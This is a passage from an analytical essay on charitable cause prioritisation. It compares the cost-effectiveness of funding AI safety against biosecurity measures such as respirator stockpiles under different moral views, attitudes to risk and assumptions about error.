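The tenfold difference is between two estimates with very large errors. A single estimate of risk reduced per dollar is typically wrong by a factor of about seven if each of its three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three. Comparing two funds involves six such inputs, so if their errors are independent, the ratio between the funds is typically wrong by a factor of about 15. With no other evidence, a tenfold lead for the biosecurity fund would then leave about a one-in-five chance that the AI fund is better.

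Most donors also have a view before they see the model. Suppose a donor thought the two funds were about equally good, and expected that judgement to be wrong by a factor of about three. Because the model's typical error is much larger, the donor should put far more weight on the earlier view. Using the usual rule for combining two uncertain estimates, this donor would conclude that Sentinel Bio is about 1.4 times as good as the AI fund, with more than a one-in-three chance that the AI fund is better.

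A donor with less confidence in the earlier view would move further towards the model's estimate. If that view could have been wrong by a factor of ten, the best estimate would be a lead of about 2.6. Both calculations assume that each fund does more good than harm, and the AI fund's published score passes that test by only 4%.

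## Which moral views and attitudes to risk change the ranking?

The value of the future cancels out of the comparison between AI safety and biosecurity if both catastrophes destroy the same future. Written out in full, the comparison is:

**value of an AI dollar ÷ value of a biosecurity dollar = (AI risk removed ÷ biological risk removed) × (loss from an AI catastrophe ÷ loss from a biological one)**

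When the last fraction is 1, only the risk removed matters. At Denkenberger's median price for AI safety, $250 million per basis point of risk removed, and the optimistic price for respirators, $600 million, AI safety does 2.4 times as much good per dollar, whether or not the donor cares about people a million years from now. To reverse that ranking, a donor would have to consider a biological catastrophe more than 2.4 times as bad as an AI one, or count benefits not measured in basis points.

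The loss from a catastrophe is the gap between the future people get if they avoid it and what happens if they don't. Both outcomes can differ between AI safety and biosecurity. For example, people who survive a pandemic may still face an AI catastrophe later. With Cotra's middle figures, a world that avoids a biological catastrophe has a 75% chance of escaping an AI one, while a world that avoids an AI catastrophe has a 98% chance of escaping a biological one. This raises AI safety's lead from a factor of 2.4 to 3.1. For someone who puts AI risk at 90%, preventing a biological catastrophe saves only a tenth of what it would save if there were no AI risk.

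### Counting only people alive today

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so it is no loss if future people are never born. A donor with this view might count only people now alive. That alone doesn't change the ranking, because extinction kills the same 8.3 billion people whatever causes it. But disasters with survivors matter much more relative to extinction. A pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity is a fifth as bad as extinction, even if civilisation recovers completely.

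The tournament's superforecasters judged AI 32 times as likely as biological threats to cause human extinction, but only 1.2 times as likely to cause a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity. If the disasters short of extinction kill a fifth of humanity on average, these forecasts imply an expected death toll by 2100 of 0.73% of humanity from AI and 0.37% from biological threats, or about twice as many deaths from AI.

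Some projects gain more from this than others. With the superforecasters' extinction risk, the $300 million respirator stockpile saves about 5,000 present lives in expectation, at $60,000 each. That figure includes the 80% chance that nobody else would have bought the stockpile. The same forecasts imply a 0.46% chance, over 20 years, of a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity. If such a pandemic would kill a fifth of the 340 million Americans and the respirators would prevent a tenth of those deaths, they would save 6.8 million people. Multiplying by the 0.46% and the 80% adds about 25,000 expected lives saved, which lowers the cost to $10,000 per life.

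AI safety work also prevents some disasters with survivors. Using the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk, Denkenberger's median cost becomes about $4,300 per present life saved, or $2,200 if the work reduces smaller AI disasters in the same proportion. Saving a life through respirators therefore costs about 4.5 times as much as saving one through AI safety, down from 14 times when only extinction is counted. If the respirators prevented half the American deaths instead of a tenth, the two costs would be about equal. These figures exclude smaller pandemics such as Covid, and including them would further improve the stockpile's cost-effectiveness.

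People alive today could also gain a great deal from advanced AI, such as cures for diseases that would otherwise kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only existing people count. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this stance overall but thinks it may form part of a better view.

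These gains mostly cancel out of the comparison too, because either catastrophe would deprive people of them. The exception is work that delays AI. About 60 million people, or 0.7% of the world's population, die each year. If well-behaved AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay must cut the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile on this view. A donor who accepts the argument should be wary of campaigns to slow AI down, but has no new reason to object to respirators or to safety research that causes no delay.

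### How good is a future without a catastrophe?

Preventing extinction only keeps the future open. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, separates that from making the future good:

**value of the future = chance of avoiding catastrophe × quality of the future if we avoid it**

He measures a future's quality as a percentage of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. In his example, which is close to his own view, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and surviving futures have an average quality of 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

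This favours at least some AI work. MacAskill's suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them accept correction, and deciding what rights digital beings should have. Hardly any biodefense work directly affects these questions. On his numbers, an AI project that removes one basis point of risk would do twice as much good if it also raised the average quality of the future from 10% to 10.00125%.

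Nobody could measure such a small change, and it might be for the worse. A method for controlling AI could also help a dictator stay in power, and an equally small fall in quality would cancel all the good the project did. MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his approach, and isn't confident that improving the future should take priority over preventing extinction. He also expects a world that narrowly avoids extinction to turn out worse than average, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, and this lowers the value of preventing either catastrophe.

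### What comes after humanity?

If a catastrophe kills everyone, something else might still settle space. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists animals that evolve a civilisation, extraterrestrials, and uncontrolled AI as possible successors, and argues that they may do worse than humanity's descendants would. A biological catastrophe leaves time for another species to evolve, while after an AI catastrophe, the AI systems may remain.

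If those AI systems have experiences that matter morally and live well, an AI takeover destroys less value than a pandemic that kills everyone. In the opening example, the respirators would rank above AI safety if the AI systems' future were worth more than 58% of humanity's. But if the AI systems create suffering on a large scale, a takeover is worse than extinction.

The comparison also depends on whether alien civilisations would use the resources humanity left unused. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that if humanity never spreads through space, others will eventually use 84% of the resources it would have used. If they created 90% as much value from the same resources, they would make up for 76% of the loss. A donor who values the far future would then consider preventing human extinction about a quarter as valuable as if no one else used those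 resources.

The effect on AI safety depends on what happens after a takeover. An AI that kills everyone and then breaks down leaves the resources to others, as a pandemic does, but one that spreads through space takes them, so nobody makes up for the loss. The table compares the two losses under different assumptions, with the value of humanity's future set at 100.

| What follows the catastrophe | Loss from AI | Loss from biology | AI ÷ biology |
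|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value in either case | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| AI systems create half as much value as humanity would | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| AI systems create suffering worth −50 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Another species recovers half the value after a pandemic | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Aliens make up 76% after a pandemic, but a worthless AI civilisation shuts them out after a takeover | 100 | 24 | 4.2 |
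| Aliens make up 76% after either catastrophe | 24 | 24 | 1 |

If an AI civilisation would keep alien civilisations from using resources they could otherwise have reached, AI safety goes from 2.4 to 10 times as cost-effective as respirators. Biodefense looks even worse if humanity is likely to lose control of AI later, because surviving a pandemic might then lead to an AI that takes resources from alien civilisations that would have used them well.

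The 84% estimate is a weak basis for moving money, because nobody has observed another civilisation, let alone assessed how well its members live. It also relies on a form of evidential decision theory, under which people treat their own choices as evidence about what similar beings elsewhere will do. The argument does not apply to donors who count only people alive today, since no alien civilisation would save them.

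### If the danger never ends

Thorstad objects to Millett and Snyder-Beattie because he doubts the "time of perils" assumption, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next decades or centuries.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán compares the value of reducing extinction risk under a time of perils and under constant risk. He considers an action that cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its current level for five years. If every year of civilisation is equally valuable, the action is worth about three days of the present world's existence under a time of perils, but only about four hours under constant risk. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might while humanity spreads through space, the action is worth about 55,000 years under a time of perils and four months under constant risk. Adding a second, later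 dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth.

The assumption can therefore reverse the choice between existential risk and global health. Suppose a donor thinks AI safety and biodefense are both ten times as good as bed nets. If the donor stops assuming a time of perils, and each year is equally valuable, both fall in value by a factor of 18, which makes them about half as good as bed nets. The ratio between AI safety and biodefense stays the same.

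The ranking can still shift if one project's effects last much longer. In Muñoz Morán's figures, a cut in risk that lasts 500 years instead of 50 is worth 2.3 times as much under a time of perils and 6.4 times as much under constant risk. Assuming constant risk might therefore favour a safety method that developers use for centuries over respirators that wear out in 20 years. Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects last beyond 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else may eventually do the same work.

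AI safety could also lose more value than biodefense if a donor had expected well-behaved AI to end the time of perils, because part of its value would then have come from protecting against other risks.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

So far, every comparison has used plain expected value. Laura Duffy distinguishes three reasons to depart from it in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study from 2023:

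- aversion to the worst outcomes, which gives extra weight to preventing the most terrible states of the world
- aversion to making no difference, which counts against projects that may achieve nothing or do harm
- ambiguity aversion, which counts against projects whose chances of success nobody knows well

Duffy applied each to hypothetical projects. A "risky" project to reduce existential risk had a larger expected benefit than a "conservative" one, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy scored both projects twice, first assuming that their effects last 100 to 1,000 years and then that they last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The scores below are exponents of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing.

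| Project | Plain expected value | Averse to worst outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity (higher level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, longer effects | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative, longer effects | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column. Many inputs are guesses. Neither existential risk project is specific to AI or biology. A respirator stockpile resembles the conservative project, and a grant for speculative AI safety research resembles the risky one. But a vaccine project can also be risky, and outside checks on AI companies might be fairly conservative.

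To see how each attitude works, suppose a donor can spend $300 million on either the stockpile or a research grant. The expected values match the costs of $600 million and $250 million per basis point, but the probabilities are invented.

| | Stockpile | Research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers risk | 80% chance, by 0.625 basis points | 15% chance, by 10 basis points |
| Has no effect | 20% chance | 80% chance |
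| Raises risk | No chance | 5% chance, by 6 basis points |
| Expected reduction | 0.5 basis points | 1.2 basis points |

**The worst outcomes.** Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a way to give bad outcomes more weight. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the gain from reaching each better one:

**risk-weighted value = worst outcome + sum of r(chance of doing at least this well) × gain over the next-worst outcome**

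The function r expresses the donor's attitude to risk. A cautious donor might square each chance, which shrinks small chances by the largest proportion. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival, and survival has a 73% chance, each basis point of reduced risk counts 1.46 times as much as it did before squaring. This applies equally to the stockpile and the grant, so the grant still ranks higher. The donor cares about the total chance of catastrophe, which the grant lowers by 1.2 basis points and the stockpile by 0.5.

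Buchak calls both kinds of project existential insurance. If expected values are equal, a cautious donor prefers insurance to a programme that reliably does a little good. The same donor prefers that programme to an "existential lottery", which slightly raises the chance of a wonderful outcome. Some of MacAskill's proposals for a better future look more like lotteries, so a cautious donor should give their benefits less weight. Duffy's table doesn't show the same gain for insurance, perhaps because her bad outcomes also include the suffering of hens and shrimp, which reducing existential risk doesn't prevent.

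**Making no difference.** Some donors want their own money to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Both options will almost certainly fail to do this. The stockpile has a 0.5 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The grant has a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of preventing one and a 0.3 in 10,000 chance of causing one.

Duffy measures this attitude by the chance of saving 1,000 people that someone would need before giving up the certainty of saving ten. Someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. Someone who needs at least 3% would reject every existential risk project in the study. One function that fits a 3% threshold is r(p) = p<sup>1.31</sup>. It reduces the stockpile's benefit from 0.5 basis points to about 0.02. The grant's benefit falls from 1.5 to 0.1, but its harm rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so it scores −0.3 and is worse than doing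 nothing. The AI fund's score turned negative for a similar reason when Rethink Priorities discounted its best results.

The stockpile scores above zero only because the example gives it no chance of doing harm. If its chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by making a government careless, were a twentieth of its chance of preventing one, it would score below zero too. A better argument for the stockpile is that it can save lives in ordinary pandemics. The Federation of American Scientists put the chance of a pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more, and the same function only halves the weight of an 11% chance. A donor who dislikes making no difference therefore has a strong reason to prefer the stockpile.

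**Unknown probabilities.** Buchak's method for ambiguity mixes the lowest and highest plausible expected values:

**value = (1 − α) × lowest estimate + α × highest estimate**

An ambiguity-averse donor sets α below one half. The $300 million stockpile is worth between 0.006 and 0.5 basis points across the range of biological risk estimates used earlier. The same spending on AI safety is worth between 0.06 and 30 basis points across the middle 90% of Denkenberger's results. If α is 0.25, the stockpile is worth 0.13 basis points and AI safety 7.5. A donor who looks only at the lowest estimates would also choose AI safety.

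But Denkenberger left out work that backfires. If the lowest plausible estimate for AI safety is below zero, a donor who looks only at the lowest estimates would choose the stockpile, however little it achieves. With α at 0.25, AI safety would rank below the stockpile only if it might plausibly add about 10 basis points of risk. Duffy's results are similar, in that conservative projects kept their scores under ambiguity aversion, while risky ones fell below zero at the higher level of aversion.

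### Whose risk is it?

Rethink Priorities finds no decisive argument for any one of these theories, so it scores its options under several of them. Aversion to making no difference is probably the hardest to defend, because the people a grant protects have no reason to care whose money protected them.

The ranking can also depend on whether donors consider their own gifts alone or everyone's together. One research grant in the example has an 80% chance of doing nothing. Twenty such grants, if they succeed or fail independently, have an over 90% chance of lowering risk overall and about a 7% chance of raising it. A donor who sees each grant as part of that larger effort has less reason to avoid the risky ones.

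Considering everyone's donations together can also favour biosecurity. Buchak shows that if other people have already given much more to one charity, a cautious donor may prefer another as a hedge, in case the popular one turns out to be less effective. Philanthropists spend several times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity. The hedge works only if the two fields are unlikely to fail together, but both might fail if AI advances so fast that neither the safety research nor the respirators are ready in time.
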